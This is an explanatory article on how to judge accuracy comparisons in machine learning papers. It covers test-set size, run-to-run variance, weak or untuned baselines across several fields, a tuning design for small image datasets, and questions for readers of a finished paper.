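On the first four datasets, 9 of the 12 accuracies are impossible with the listed test sets. The other three are possible, but about three would fit by coincidence even if the percentages had no connection to those test sets. The rice figures would pass this check whatever they were, because one picture in 1,400 is 0.07 points, which makes every percentage with one decimal place possible. With two decimal places, the check works for test sets of up to several thousand pictures.

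A failed check doesn't show what went wrong. The author may have listed the wrong counts, averaged several runs without saying so, or copied a number incorrectly. In each case, a reader can't calculate a reliable range or p-value from the published table.

### Test sizes in medical imaging papers

Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues (2025), in *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?*, estimated how often reported leads could be due to chance. They examined 347 papers from MICCAI 2023, a selective medical imaging conference. Of these, 126 were about classification and 221 about segmentation. Two researchers read each paper independently, and others settled disagreements.

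More than 80% of the papers claimed their method did best, usually by printing its score in bold. Only 13% of the classification papers and 10% of the segmentation papers used a significance test. Among classification papers with a test set, the median size was 500 images, and a quarter had 98 or fewer. The best method's median lead over the second best was one percentage point of accuracy.

For each paper with enough information, the researchers then calculated the probability that the second-ranked method was really at least as good as the first. They call this the probability of a false claim. It can't exceed 50%, because the first method scored higher. They could calculate it for the 43 classification papers that had a separate test set, stated its size and gave accuracies for at least two methods.

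Their method is Bayesian: it starts with a neutral assumption about how good the methods are and updates it with the reported results. Let x₁ be the number of test images that only the first method got right, and x₂ the number that only the second got right. Before seeing the results, the researchers treat every combination of the four possible outcomes (both right, both wrong, only the first right, only the second right) as equally plausible. After the update, the chances p₁ and p₂ that only the first or only the second method is right on a new image follow a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution for shares that add up to one:

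(p₁, p₂, rest) ~ Dirichlet(x₁ + 1, x₂ + 1, n − x₁ − x₂ + 2)

They drew many random samples from this distribution and counted how often p₁ was no larger than p₂.

The answer depends only on x₁ and x₂, as in McNemar's test. It equals the chance of at least x₁ + 1 heads in x₁ + x₂ + 1 tosses of a fair coin. For Tanvir and colleagues' fine-tuned networks, it is 1/128, or 0.8%. For Avro and colleagues' VGG-16, it is between 13% and 23%.

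Papers rarely report x₁ and x₂, so Christodoulou and colleagues had to estimate them. They ran five architectures on 12 medical classification tasks and found that two methods were both right on a median of 67% of images. They applied this figure to every paper, adjusting it where the reported accuracies made it impossible.

The probability of a false claim was above 5% in 86% of the classification papers and above 30% in 58% of them. For segmentation papers, the shares were lower, at 53% and 25%, despite a median of only 62 test images. This is because each image contains many points to label, which provide more information than a single right or wrong answer.

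These results show that most of the papers had too few test images to establish the lead they reported. They don't show that 86% of the claims are false, because a paper with a 10% probability of a false claim counts towards the 86% even though its method is probably better.

Christodoulou and colleagues estimate that a one-point lead in accuracy needs a test set at least eight times the median size, or about 4,000 images. Suppose two methods disagree on 15% of the images. A one-point lead on 500 images then means that 40 images favour one method and 35 the other, and the probability of a false claim is about 28%. On 4,000 images, the split would be 320 to 280, and the probability would fall to about 5%. It falls because the lead grows eightfold, from 5 images to 40, while the typical random difference grows only about threefold.

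The 67% figure is the weakest part of the analysis, because it comes from a private collection of tasks and real pairs of methods may agree more or less often. The researchers repeated the calculation with 47% and 83% and reached the same overall conclusion. The sample of 43 classification papers is also small and comes from one conference. The estimates are probably too low in one respect, because they allow for luck in the choice of test images but not for luck in training or for the tuning advantages described in earlier sections.

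### Luck in training and in the split

McNemar's test and the ranges above treat each trained network as fixed, so they can show which of two trained networks is better. But a paper that proposes a new design usually claims more broadly that training this design tends to give better networks than training the design it is compared with. Researchers have to repeat the training to test that claim.

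Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) did the most detailed older study of this variation, *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*. They used five tasks, including CIFAR-10 classification with a VGG network and two language tasks with BERT, a pretrained language model. They varied one source of chance at a time, such as the starting weights, the order of the training examples, or the choice of examples for training and testing, and trained the model 200 times for each source.

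Changing which examples were in the training and test sets produced the most variance, usually more than twice as much as changing the starting weights. Repeating the hyperparameter search, with everything else fixed, had about the same effect as changing the starting weights. On the three classification tasks tested, the variation from changing the data was close to what the standard error formula predicts from the size of the test set, so most of it seems to come from having too few test examples.

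Averaging several runs helps less than one might expect if the runs share a data split and one set of tuned hyperparameters. Let σ² be the variance of one run's score and ρ the correlation between runs that the shared choices create. The average of k runs then has a variance of

σ²/k + ρσ²(k − 1)/k

As k grows, the first term vanishes but the second approaches ρσ². With ρ = 0.5, the average of any number of runs is no more precise than the average of two fully independent ones. Bouthillier and colleagues found a similar limit when they changed only the starting weights. Even on the task where this helped most, averaging 100 runs was about as precise as averaging two complete repetitions with new splits and new hyperparameter searches. When they changed everything except the hyperparameters, 100 runs matched the precision of between 2 and 100 complete repetitions, depending on the task, and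 took about a fiftieth of the computing time of 100 complete repetitions.

They also simulated researchers who ran each method once and declared one better if its lead was at least the size of a typical published improvement. These researchers declared a winner about 10% of the time when the methods were equally good, and missed about 75% of the differences that were large enough to matter.

The five tasks and their models are old, and none involves comparing a custom network with a pretrained one. Newer experiments show that the spread across seeds depends heavily on the task. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) cites a 2021 experiment by Picard in which ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet had a standard deviation of only 0.1 points, though the best and worst of 50 seeds were half a point apart. The 2026 paper itself measured how often software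 can prove that small changes to an input won't alter the network's answer, and found a standard deviation of 28.8% across ten seeds.

Accuracy tends to vary more between runs when the training set is small. In *A solution to generalized learning from small training sets* (2025), ResNet-50 trained from scratch on a very small set of object images averaged 58.0% accuracy over 80 runs, with a standard deviation of about 3 points. The first 8 runs gave nearly the same average and standard deviation, so in that case they were enough to estimate both.

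More training data doesn't always make single runs more reliable. *A Tale of Two Variances* (2026), on networks that estimate their own uncertainty, warns that the spread between runs can rise at some training set sizes before falling again. A larger test set doesn't guarantee a small spread either. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) trained an object detector three times on each of several small datasets. The dataset with 500 test images had one of the largest spreads relative to its average score, and the one with 34 had the smallest. Three runs give only a rough estimate of spread, but test set size wasn't the main cause of these differences.

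The spread across repeated runs can also leave out the variation that comes from which pictures are in the test set. *Synthetic and Derived Training Images for Campus Waste Detection* (2026) ran each of its main settings with the same four seeds. It notes that the resulting intervals describe variation among those runs and don't cover new photographs or new splits. A result reported as "95.1% ± 0.2" over five seeds on one set of 90 pictures may therefore look far more precise than it is, because its Wilson range would still be about 9 points wide.

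### What one run per model leaves unknown

Researchers estimate run-to-run variance from the differences between runs, so they need at least two. The usual formula adds up the squared distances of k scores from their average and divides by k − 1. With one run, this is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. A table with one score per network therefore can't show whether a gap is larger than the variation between runs of the same network.

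That variation could matter a great deal for small datasets. If a network's accuracy has a standard deviation of 3 points, as ResNet-50's did on the object images, two runs of the same network will differ by more than 8 points about one time in 20. Tanvir and colleagues' fine-tuned networks led their custom one by 8.8 points on road damage. The custom network might vary less than ResNet-50 did, and a fine-tuned network that gets nearly everything right has little room to vary. But they report only one run of each, so their table doesn't show whether a second run of the custom network would have got 59 pictures right or 65.

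## Do other fields show the same pattern?

Researchers in several other fields have checked whether published gaps remain with better baselines. Some improve a comparison's baseline and measure the gap again, as the audits in image recognition did. This shows how much of that gap came from a weak baseline. But auditors tend to pick well-known papers or ones whose code still runs, so it doesn't show how common weak baselines are. Others read many papers and count those that used a weak baseline. This can show how common they are, under one definition of "weak", but not whether the new methods would have won a fair comparison.

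### Early results from language models and recommender systems

In 2017, many language models were recurrent networks, which read a text one word at a time. The standard design, the LSTM, was 20 years old, and researchers had published newer designs with better scores. Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (*On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, 2017) ran a large automatic hyperparameter search for LSTMs and two of these newer designs. The tuned LSTMs did better than both.

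*Regularizing and Optimizing LSTM Language Models* (2017) independently found that a well-tuned LSTM could compete with complex custom architectures. One of those architectures used a component that an automated search had designed specifically for language modelling, much as some researchers design a custom network for one image dataset.

Recommender systems suggest films or products to users. Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019), in *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, examined 18 neural methods and could reproduce only 7 with reasonable effort. Simple heuristics often beat 6 of those 7. In a follow-up, *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research*, Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues (2019) found that simple methods, such as recommending what people with similar tastes liked, could beat 11 of 12 reproducible neural methods.

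### Classic graph networks

A graph is a set of items with links between them, such as research papers and their citations. Classic graph networks update each item's representation using its direct neighbours. Graph transformers, a newer design, can use every item in the graph, and many papers reported that these models classify items more accurately than classic networks.

*Classic GNNs are Strong Baselines* (Luo, Shi and Wu, 2024) tuned three classic networks on 18 datasets and retrained the transformers with the same search ranges. A classic network came first on 17 of the 18. The next table compares GCN, the simplest of the three, with the best of seven transformers on five of the datasets. The transformer's lead is given in percentage points and is negative where GCN was ahead.

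| Dataset | GCN, published | GCN, tuned | Transformer's published lead | Transformer's lead after tuning both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora (citations) | 81.6% | 85.1% | 2.9 | −0.3 |
| Computer (products) | 89.7% | 94.0% | 4.0 | −0.2 |
| Photo (products) | 92.7% | 96.1% | 3.8 | 0.5 |
| CS (co-authors) | 92.9% | 96.2% | 2.8 | −0.2 |
| WikiCS (web pages) | 77.5% | 80.3% | 2.6 | 0.0 |

The best transformer score rose by at most 0.3 points on these datasets, so nearly all of the change came from the baseline. Most of the remaining differences are about the size of the spread between runs or smaller. They are better evidence that the two kinds of network are about equally accurate on these datasets than that the classic ones are more accurate.

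Luo and colleagues describe their tuning as slight, but the options they list allow 2,160 combinations. Some of those options, including the number of layers, normalization, and shortcut connections between layers, change the network's design, so the tuned GCN is a somewhat different network from the published one. The results don't show how much tuning only the learning rate and dropout would have achieved.

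In *Unlocking the Potential of Classic GNNs for Graph-level Tasks*, Luo, Shi and Wu (2025) extended their work to predicting properties of whole graphs, such as molecules. They added up to six techniques to three classic networks and treated each technique as a setting to tune. The improved networks ranked in the top three on all 14 datasets and first on eight.

Two of the six techniques come from transformers, so this result is weaker evidence of poor tuning. It mainly shows that a network can do well on these tasks without letting every item draw on every other. Tönshoff and colleagues had earlier tuned a few hyperparameters of classic networks on some of the same datasets, which helped considerably but still left the networks short of the transformers overall. Luo and colleagues also took the transformers' scores from the original papers instead of retraining the models, so this time the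 tuning may have favoured the classic networks.

### Physical simulations

The Well is a 15-terabyte collection of physical simulations, from sound waves to exploding stars. Researchers use it to train networks that predict a simulation's next state faster than a conventional solver can calculate it. Its creators published scores for four networks. They trained each for at most 12 hours with little or no tuning and presented the results as examples. Later papers still used those scores as baselines.

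Pincha, Dimnaku and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of Neural Operator Baselines on 'The Well' Dataset*, tested how much a short search over configurations would change the published baseline results. They tuned the TFNO, one of the two published neural operator baselines. It splits a physical field into waves of different frequencies, applies learned weights to the lower frequencies, and recombines them. They tried tens of configurations per dataset, each for at most 12 hours on one graphics card. They also gave the network only the current state of the simulation, while the published baselines could use up to four past states.

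The tuned TFNO had a lower error than both published neural operators on 15 of 17 tasks. The table shows the ratio of each published error to the tuned TFNO's error.

| Task | Published TFNO | Best of the four published networks |
|---|---|---|
| Rayleigh–Taylor instability (mixing fluids) | over 75 | over 75 |
| Water flowing around a rotating planet | 27.1 | 27.1 |
| Sound waves in a maze | 22.1 | 0.7 |
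| Magnetized fluid | 1.7 | 0.8 |
| Convection in giant stars | 0.9 | 0.9 |

On the first task, all four published networks had errors above 10, on a scale where always predicting the average gives an error of 1. They had learned nothing useful, much like the VGG-16 networks that put every picture in the same category.

In the maze, the tuned TFNO had less than a twentieth of the published TFNO's error, but one of the two published convolutional networks still did better. Nobody had tuned the convolutional baselines equally, so these results don't establish that convolutional networks suit mazes and neural operators suit planets. For the same reason, Pincha and colleagues decline to rank the architectures and warn against using their own scores as new baselines.

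The 12-hour limit also affected the results. Seven of the 17 selected runs were still improving when time ran out. With 36 hours per run on the maze, the search selected a larger network with a lower learning rate, and the error fell by a further factor of 4.7.

The researchers trained each chosen configuration only once, so the small differences could be due to chance. One of them, Anandkumar, also helped invent the type of network they tuned. Neither point is likely to explain a 20-fold improvement, but both are reasons not to read much into the tasks where the errors were nearly equal.

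### Graph methods built on language models

Some newer graph methods use a large language model to process the text attached to each item. *Big Claims, Small Margins* (Podstawski, 2026) compared the best result these methods achieved in three recent studies with baselines that need little compute, on 24 tasks. The paper gave each baseline 50 tuning trials and chose settings using only validation data.

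One baseline, Correct & Smooth, starts with a simple classifier based on word counts and adjusts its predictions using the known labels of linked items. It trailed the best language-model method by a median of 2.3 points, and on 15 of the 24 tasks it was within 3 points or ahead. But the language-model method was significantly better on 12 of the 22 tasks where a significance test was possible, and it led by almost 11 points on Reddit discussions.

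Choosing the best of several language-model methods by their results on the test data makes that method look slightly too good, which puts the baseline at a disadvantage. But Podstawski didn't rerun the language-model methods, and more tuning might have improved them as well.

The study also found problems in the released code and tables of several papers. One paper's code for loading a citation dataset matched texts with the wrong labels. A simple text classifier scored 29% when Podstawski reproduced that step and 81% with the correct labels. In another paper, all 32 baseline scores in one part of a table were identical to those in an earlier paper, with no attribution. Two papers reported scores 12.5 points apart for the same method on the same data split, apparently with different configurations.

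A baseline can be weak even when it needs no new training. In *Selecting Language Models for Social Science*, Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar (2026) describe how Chandak and colleagues checked seven papers on reinforcement learning, a method of further training language models. Each paper's baseline was the same model before that training, and the papers reported much lower scores for it than earlier sources had. Stoltz and colleagues suggest that the wording of the prompt or errors in reading the model's answers could cause such differences.

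### A case where tuning did not close the gap

Tuning doesn't always close the gap. Narang and colleagues tried 25 configurations of the Universal Transformer, but it still performed worse than the standard transformer. Here the untuned model was the newer design, so more tuning could have shown that the researchers had dismissed it unfairly.

The Universal Transformer applies one block of layers repeatedly instead of stacking different blocks. The researchers tried 25 configurations, varying the number of repetitions, parts of the block, the width of the network and the learning-rate schedule. The only changes that helped were cutting the repetitions from 16 to 2 and making the network slightly larger, so the best version used much less of the repetition that distinguishes the design. Twenty-five configurations can't cover all those settings, but they make it less likely that one badly chosen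 setting explains the gap.

Some other changes to the transformer did help without any extra tuning. Replacing the activation function in each block with one called SwiGLU lowered the loss from 2.18 to 2.13, a drop about ten times the spread between runs.

### Two counts of weak baselines

In *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, McGreivy and Hakim (2024) looked for every paper that used machine learning to solve equations of fluid flow and that compared the method's speed with a conventional solver's. They found 82, of which 76 reported that the new method was better. They judged that 60 of those 76 (79%) had used a weak baseline.

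A baseline was weak if the comparison broke either of two rules. The first was to compare speeds at equal accuracy, or accuracy at equal speed. A conventional solver can run much faster on a coarser grid, so timing a very accurate solver against a rough prediction is misleading. The second was to compare against an efficient solver for the equation in question.

They also repeated ten of the comparisons with stronger baselines, and the conventional solver did better in seven. One network had been reported as 1,000 times faster than a conventional solver, but a better solver was 10 times faster than the network. Another network's speed advantage shrank from 1,000 times to 7. The ten comparisons came mostly from highly cited papers on simpler problems, so 7 in 10 isn't an estimate for the whole field.

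A count of published comparisons also misses those that authors chose not to publish. To look for such omissions, McGreivy and Hakim examined 60 papers on a method that is generally slower than conventional solvers. Only 5 of them mentioned relative speed or computing requirements in their abstracts, compared with 61 of the 76 papers reporting a win.

Yang and Wang (2026), in *How the Classical Baseline Shapes Machine-Learning Speed Claims in Topology Optimization*, adapted the same two rules to topology optimization, which decides where to place material in a structure, for example to make a bracket as stiff as possible for its weight. Their random sample included 28 papers whose main claim was about speed or cost, and they counted 8 of these (29%) as breaking at least one rule. The two audits differ in several ways that affect their rates.

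| | Fluid equations | Topology optimization |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | All that the researchers could find | Random sample of freely accessible papers |
| Judges | The researchers | Language models |
| When a baseline counts as inefficient | Evidence of a slow program, or a type of solver far less efficient than the best for that equation | Only with stated or measured evidence that it was slow |
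| Weak baselines | 60 of 76 (79%) | 8 of 28 (29%) |

All 8 failures in topology optimization came from comparing designs of unequal quality. No paper failed the efficiency rule, but 15 of the 28 gave too little information to judge and were counted as passes. Only one named its equation solver. The 29% failure rate is therefore not evidence that conventional programs in this field are usually efficient.

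The rate also depended on who judged and how strictly, so a single percentage from such an audit is hard to interpret without knowing how it defined failure. When Yang and Wang reviewed the verdicts themselves, they counted 11 failures instead of 8. Counting papers with incomplete evidence or a likely problem as failures would raise the total to 24, or 86%. Two language models judging separately often disagreed about both rules.

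Yang and Wang also reran the released code of eight methods. For one of them, a network called OAT that generates a design directly, they changed the comparison in stages:

| Comparison, on the finer of two grids | OAT's speed advantage |
|---|---|
| Times implied by the original paper | 134 times |
| Both original programs on one computer | 79 times |
| Conventional program with a faster equation solver | 19 times |
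| Conventional program stopped once its design was as good | 3.5 times |

The faster solver and the earlier stopping point each cut the advantage by a factor of four or five. The researchers identified the stopping point after the runs, which a user couldn't do, so the last row is the conventional program's best case. OAT still had an advantage on this grid. A second method studied in depth was slower than the improved conventional program on all six problems. Of the other six methods, two kept their advantage, one lost most of it, one fell behind, and two couldn't be compared fairly.

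### Baselines built by a language model

Papers leave out strong baselines partly because building them takes time and skill. Ellington, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines*, tested whether a language model could build them. They took 36 prediction tasks from papers that had each introduced a deep learning method in *Nature*, *Science*, *Cell* or a related journal. For each task, Claude Opus 5 made five separate attempts to write a program that trained a baseline. Each program could run for up to 30 minutes, without a graphics card or pretrained weights.

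The researchers measured how much of the deep model's advantage over a trivial predictor each baseline recovered. A trivial predictor might always give the most common answer. The formula is

(baseline − trivial) / (deep model − trivial)

If the trivial predictor scores 50%, the deep model 90% and the baseline 88%, the baseline recovers 38 of the deep model's 40-point gain over the trivial predictor, or 95%. Across the 36 tasks, the median share recovered was 95.5% and the mean was 85.7%. On 12 tasks, the typical automatic baseline matched or beat the published deep model.

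A baseline that recovers most of the gap can still have an importantly different error rate. If the trivial predictor scored 50% and the deep model 99%, a baseline that recovered 95.5% of the gap would score 96.8% and make about three times as many errors as the deep model.

The baselines are also "simple" only in a loose sense. The prompt asked for a reasonable baseline rather than a simple one. Of the 157 programs that produced a valid score, 47 used PyTorch, a toolkit for neural networks, and another 85 used gradient-boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees. The instructions for most tasks also included the deep model's score, so the language model had a target score, though it had no access to the test answers.

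Another 23 attempts produced no valid score. Counting them as zero lowers the mean to 79.6% and leaves the median unchanged. The baselines did worst on six tasks with raw sequences or molecular structures as input, recovering less than half of the gap. The sample includes only papers with public data, so it may not represent these journals as a whole. Still, in 12 cases an ordinary method matched a deep model reported in a leading journal.

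### How far the findings carry over to small image datasets

The closest parallel is probably the work on classic graph networks, which also measures accuracy in percentage points and uses some datasets about as small as those in custom-network papers (Cora has 2,708 items). Tuning raised GCN's accuracy by 1 to 4 points on the eight datasets whose links mostly join similar items. This closed the published gaps on most of them, but it would not close a 15-point gap. The audits of image recognition found larger changes when training images were scarce, and they are better evidence for this case.

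Corrections to accuracy gaps are smaller than the very large corrections to speed claims in physics and engineering. Speed has no upper limit, so comparing against a slow program or an unnecessarily precise solution can exaggerate a speed advantage a thousandfold. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, and two networks that have both learned something useful rarely differ by more than a few tens of percentage points. Both kinds of comparison still need to be made at equal quality or equal computation. Comparing a custom network that stops after 10 epochs with a fully trained backbone has a similar problem to timing a rough prediction against a precise solver.

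These studies also provide little evidence about pretraining. Most compare networks that start from random weights, or compare networks with conventional programs. The automatic baselines could not use pretrained weights, although a fine-tuned pretrained backbone is often the strongest easy baseline for a dataset of a few thousand photographs. A similar test on small image datasets would have to allow pretrained backbones.

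In most of these fields, the older method was the weak baseline, but in comparisons of custom and pretrained networks it can be either model. Some authors propose the custom network and run each pretrained backbone only once, while others recommend the pretrained backbone and barely train the custom network.

The 79% and 29% figures also don't give the chance that a given image paper has a weak baseline, because neither count covered image classification. A count of custom-network papers would face the difficulty that Yang and Wang had with equation solvers. These papers rarely say how many settings the authors tried for each network, so judges would have to leave many cases undecided.

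## How should such a comparison be run and read?

On a dataset of about 1,000 images, a fair comparison between a custom network and a pretrained one takes about 100 short training runs, which one graphics card can finish in an afternoon. Pretraining the custom network is the only part that needs a lot of compute, and a group without the resources for it can still learn a lot from the other runs.

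### A design for 1,000 pictures

The authors first set aside 250 pictures for testing, keeping all pictures of the same patient or plant together. Each run then uses 600 of the remaining 750 pictures for training and 150 for validation. The authors fill all four cells of the two-by-two table (custom or standard architecture, random or pretrained weights) in the same way:

1. Write down a range for each setting to be tuned. Networks that start from random weights need a higher range of learning rates than pretrained ones.
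2. Draw 20 combinations of settings at random from those ranges and train one network with each.
3. Take the combination with the best validation accuracy and train five more networks with it, each with a new random seed and a new division of the 750 pictures.
4. When every choice is final, score these five networks once on the test pictures. Publish the mean, the spread and each network's answer for every picture, so that readers can run McNemar's test.

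The next table gives the cost, with the same limits on epochs that Graemer and Di Caprio used for their scratch and pretrained networks.

| Cell | Search runs | Final runs | Epochs per run | Pictures processed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Custom, random weights | 20 | 5 | 200 | 3.0 million |
| Standard, random weights | 20 | 5 | 200 | 3.0 million |
| Standard, pretrained | 20 | 5 | 50 | 0.75 million |
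| Custom, pretrained | 20 | 5 | 50 | 0.75 million, plus 115 million for pretraining |

At an assumed 500 pictures per second, the 100 runs take about 4 hours. Pretraining the custom network on ImageNet for 90 epochs would take another 64 hours. Authors who leave out the pretrained custom network can still estimate the effects of architecture and pretraining from the other three cells.

Discarded versions of the custom network count as trials too. If the authors tried 15 arrangements of layers, they should explore a similar range of options for the pretrained model, such as trying several backbones and varying how many layers they freeze.

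Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Muon Actually Win?*, used much the same design to compare two optimizers, Muon and AdamW, on small language models and image classifiers. They tried 23 settings per optimizer on each task, selected the best on validation data, trained those with five paired seeds, and fixed all their analysis rules before opening the test sets. To save time, they shortened training during the search, from 100 epochs to 20 for the image classifiers, which risks favouring settings that learn quickly over ones that end up better.

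Their results also suggest that 20 trials is a reasonable number. They simulated smaller searches by drawing at random from the 23 settings. On average, the best of five draws had a validation loss within 2% of the lowest in the pool, and the best of ten was within 1%. But they had built those pools in stages, extending the ranges after a first search, so authors who start with wider ranges may need more trials.

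A validation set of 150 pictures can easily mislead a hyperparameter search. In *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, which mostly uses tabular data rather than pictures, about 10% of the searches that had found a real improvement at some point ended with settings that did worse on test data than the first ones tried. This was more common with 500 examples than with 5,000, and less common with cross-validation, which rotates the validation set through the data.

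The test set is small too. If two networks disagree on 25 of the 250 test pictures, the stronger one must be right on at least 18 of those for the difference to be significant, which is a lead of 4.4 points. With about 17 hours of computing instead of 4, the authors could fix one of these two problems. They could use five-fold cross-validation in the search, or repeat the whole procedure four times with a different quarter of the pictures as the test set each time. With all 1,000 pictures tested and disagreement on 100, a lead of about 2.2 points would be enough, though this figure is approximate because the four training sets overlap. Repeating the procedure is probably better if the gap is only a few points.

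### Plotting accuracy against the number of trials

The 20 search runs in each cell can also show how much the ranking depends on tuning. In *Show Your Work with Confidence*, Lourie, Cho and He (2023) recommend plotting the median result of a search of k trials, the score such a search has an even chance of reaching. They prefer the median to the expected maximum because it is easier to interpret and to bound.

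To find it, sort the validation scores and take the lowest score v for which

(share of trials scoring v or less)ᵏ ≥ 0.5

With 20 trials and k = 5, this is the third-highest score, since 0.90⁵ is 0.59 and 0.85⁵ is 0.44. With k = 10, it is the second-highest. The authors plot the score against k, with one curve for each model. The method assumes independent random trials, so it doesn't work for settings adjusted by hand after seeing earlier scores.

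The invented figures below give such curves, in percent, for a pretrained backbone and three possible custom networks.

| Trials | Pretrained backbone | Custom network A | Custom network B | Custom network C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.0 | 74.0 | 78.0 | 62.0 |
| 2 | 88.0 | 77.0 | 83.0 | 68.0 |
| 5 | 89.5 | 80.0 | 88.5 | 75.0 |
| 10 | 90.0 | 81.0 | 91.0 | 81.0 |
| 20 | 90.0 | 81.0 | 92.0 | 86.0 |

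Network A's curve stays at least 9 points below the backbone's, and both are flat after 10 trials. More trials from the same ranges are unlikely to change that ranking, though different ranges might.

Network B overtakes the backbone between 5 and 10 trials, so a paper should report both the early and late results. If a custom trial takes four times as long as a backbone trial, however, 5 custom trials take as long as 20 backbone trials, and the backbone is still ahead when given equal time, 90.0% to 88.5%. Lourie and colleagues recommend multiplying the number of trials by the average time or compute per trial before plotting.

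The backbone is the better choice for anyone with 20 tuning trials or fewer. Network C gained 5 points between its 10th and 20th trials, so the data can't show which network is better when both are fully tuned.

Lourie, He and Cho (2025), in *Hyperparameter Loss Surfaces Are Simple Near their Optima*, offer a way to extrapolate curves that are still rising. Near the best settings, accuracy drops roughly in proportion to the square of the distance from them. If γ settings matter, the chance that a random trial lands within d points of the best possible score is then proportional to d^(γ/2). The typical shortfall after k trials therefore shrinks like k^(−2/γ), ignoring noise from random seeds. Halving the shortfall takes twice as many trials if two settings matter and four times as many if four do. The formula closely fitted 1,024 runs of ResNet-18 on ImageNet, as well as two language tasks.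 However, the researchers extrapolated from 48 trials, more than twice as many as in the design above.

Curves from few trials can be badly wrong. The 2023 paper compares two text classifiers using two samples of 25 trials each. In one sample, the second classifier overtook the first after 13 or 20 trials, depending on the formula, but in the other it never did. The paper adds a confidence band around each curve and tentatively suggests how to compare two curves. Evidence for a difference is weak if one band excludes the other model's curve, fair if each band excludes the other's curve, and strong if the bands don't overlap over a large part of the range. Putting an upper limit on the first k points at 80% confidence takes about 6.25 × k trials, so 20 trials are enough for only the first three points. The rest of the curve is a rough guide.

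### Six questions for a finished paper

Readers usually can't rerun the experiments, but they can work out which explanations of an accuracy gap the paper leaves open. The questions below start with the ones that most often settle this.

1. What did the authors train? Look for whether they froze each backbone, fine-tuned it or trained it from scratch, and check the number of trainable weights if they give it. If every pretrained row is frozen, freezing may explain a custom network's win. If no standard network started from random weights, the paper can't separate architecture from pretraining.
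2. For how long? Multiply the epochs by the number of training pictures, and look for accuracy that was still rising at the end. If a custom network loses after a short run, it may simply have needed longer. If it wins after a short run, training length is an unlikely explanation, unless the authors also cut the backbone's training short.
3. Which models did they tune? Count discarded designs and adjustments for individual datasets. Extra tuning remains a possible explanation if the winner had more of it, but not if the loser did. If the paper doesn't say, leave the question open for both models.
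4. On which pictures did they choose the settings, including the best epoch? If they used the test pictures, part of the winner's lead may be luck, especially if they tuned only the winner. Copies of training pictures in the test set raise scores as well, possibly by different amounts.
5. How many test pictures does the gap amount to? Below six, chance remains a good explanation. Above that, it depends on how many mistakes the models share. With one run per model, luck in training also remains open.
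6. Does the baseline match results elsewhere? A score far below what others got with the same backbone on the same pictures suggests a weak baseline. A matching score makes a mistake in the setup less likely, but both groups may have used the same poor defaults.

### The six questions applied to one table

Suppose a paper introduces a custom network that sorts photographs of tea leaves into five conditions. The dataset has 1,000 photographs, 200 of each condition, and the authors train on 800 and test on the other 200. They train every model once for 50 epochs, with Adam and a learning rate of 0.001, and keep the weights from the epoch with the best test accuracy. They report trying 24 versions of their design before settling on one. They conclude that a task-specific architecture outperforms transfer learning.

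| Model | Trainable weights | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Custom network | 1.2 million | 94.0% |
| EfficientNet-B0, pretrained | 6,405 | 89.0% |
| ResNet-50, pretrained | 10,245 | 86.0% |
| VGG-16, pretrained | 134 million | 20.0% |

The numbers of trainable weights show which backbones were fine-tuned. ResNet-50 has 10,245 and EfficientNet-B0 has 6,405, which are the sizes of new classifiers for five conditions (2,048 × 5 + 5 and 1,280 × 5 + 5), so the authors froze both backbones. They fine-tuned only VGG-16, which probably failed to train at that learning rate, since its 20% accuracy is what a network gets by predicting the same condition every time. The table therefore contains no working fine-tuned backbone, and freezing could explain the whole gap.

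Fifty epochs on 800 photographs is a short training run for a network that starts from random weights. More training might have raised the custom network's score, so training length doesn't explain its higher score.

Tuning might explain the custom network's lead, because that network had 24 trials and each backbone had one. If the 24 versions' scores had a standard deviation of 2 points, the best version would beat the average one by about 3.9 points, which is most of the 5-point lead over EfficientNet-B0. The authors also used the test photographs to pick the winning version and the best epochs, so some of the lead is probably luck.

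The custom network got 188 photographs right, EfficientNet-B0 178 and ResNet-50 172. The lead of 10 over EfficientNet-B0 is significant only if EfficientNet-B0 got at most 5 of the custom network's 12 errors right. It would have got about 11 of them right if the two networks' mistakes were unrelated. The lead of 16 over ResNet-50 gives a p-value below 0.02 regardless of how the mistakes overlap, but that p-value doesn't account for choices made using the test photographs.

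Suppose another group fine-tuned all of ResNet-50 on the same photographs at a learning rate of 0.0001 and reached 95% accuracy. The group may have used different test photographs, but its result means the first paper's ResNet-50 was probably a weak baseline.

At most, the table shows that this trained custom network probably classifies more photographs of this kind correctly than a new classifier trained with these settings on frozen ResNet-50 features. The evidence doesn't establish that the custom network is more accurate than frozen EfficientNet-B0. It also doesn't support the paper's conclusion about transfer learning, because the only attempt at fine-tuning failed.

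### What REFORMS and COSEAL ask for

Two published standards cover much of this. REFORMS is a 32-item checklist that Kapoor and colleagues drew up by consensus among 19 researchers. Under it, authors should explain how they selected the models they report, describe their hyperparameter tuning, justify their baselines, and say how they trained and optimized those baselines. Kapoor and colleagues warn that a baseline may be weak if authors select it by a different method from their own model. Other items cover related images that appear in both the training and test sets, uncertainty, and statistical tests. REFORMS is meant for research that uses a model's performance as evidence for a scientific claim. Papers that mainly propose a new network fall outside that scope, though Kapoor and colleagues say parts of the checklist could still help them.

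The COSEAL guidelines of December 2025 are more demanding about tuning. COSEAL is a research network that studies how to choose and configure algorithms automatically, and Eimer and colleagues wrote the guidelines for that field. Besides equal treatment for baselines, they ask for a search range that includes existing default values and is wide enough to contain the best values. They also ask researchers to standardize these decisions across all methods, justify any exceptions and document the process. One pitfall they describe is using 80% of the computing budget to refine a new method and leaving very little for the baselines. They recommend showing performance at several budgets, because the ranking of methods can change.

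Neither standard sets a minimum number of trials. Different learning-rate ranges for random and pretrained weights fit the COSEAL rule as a justified exception.

### Whether checklists change practice

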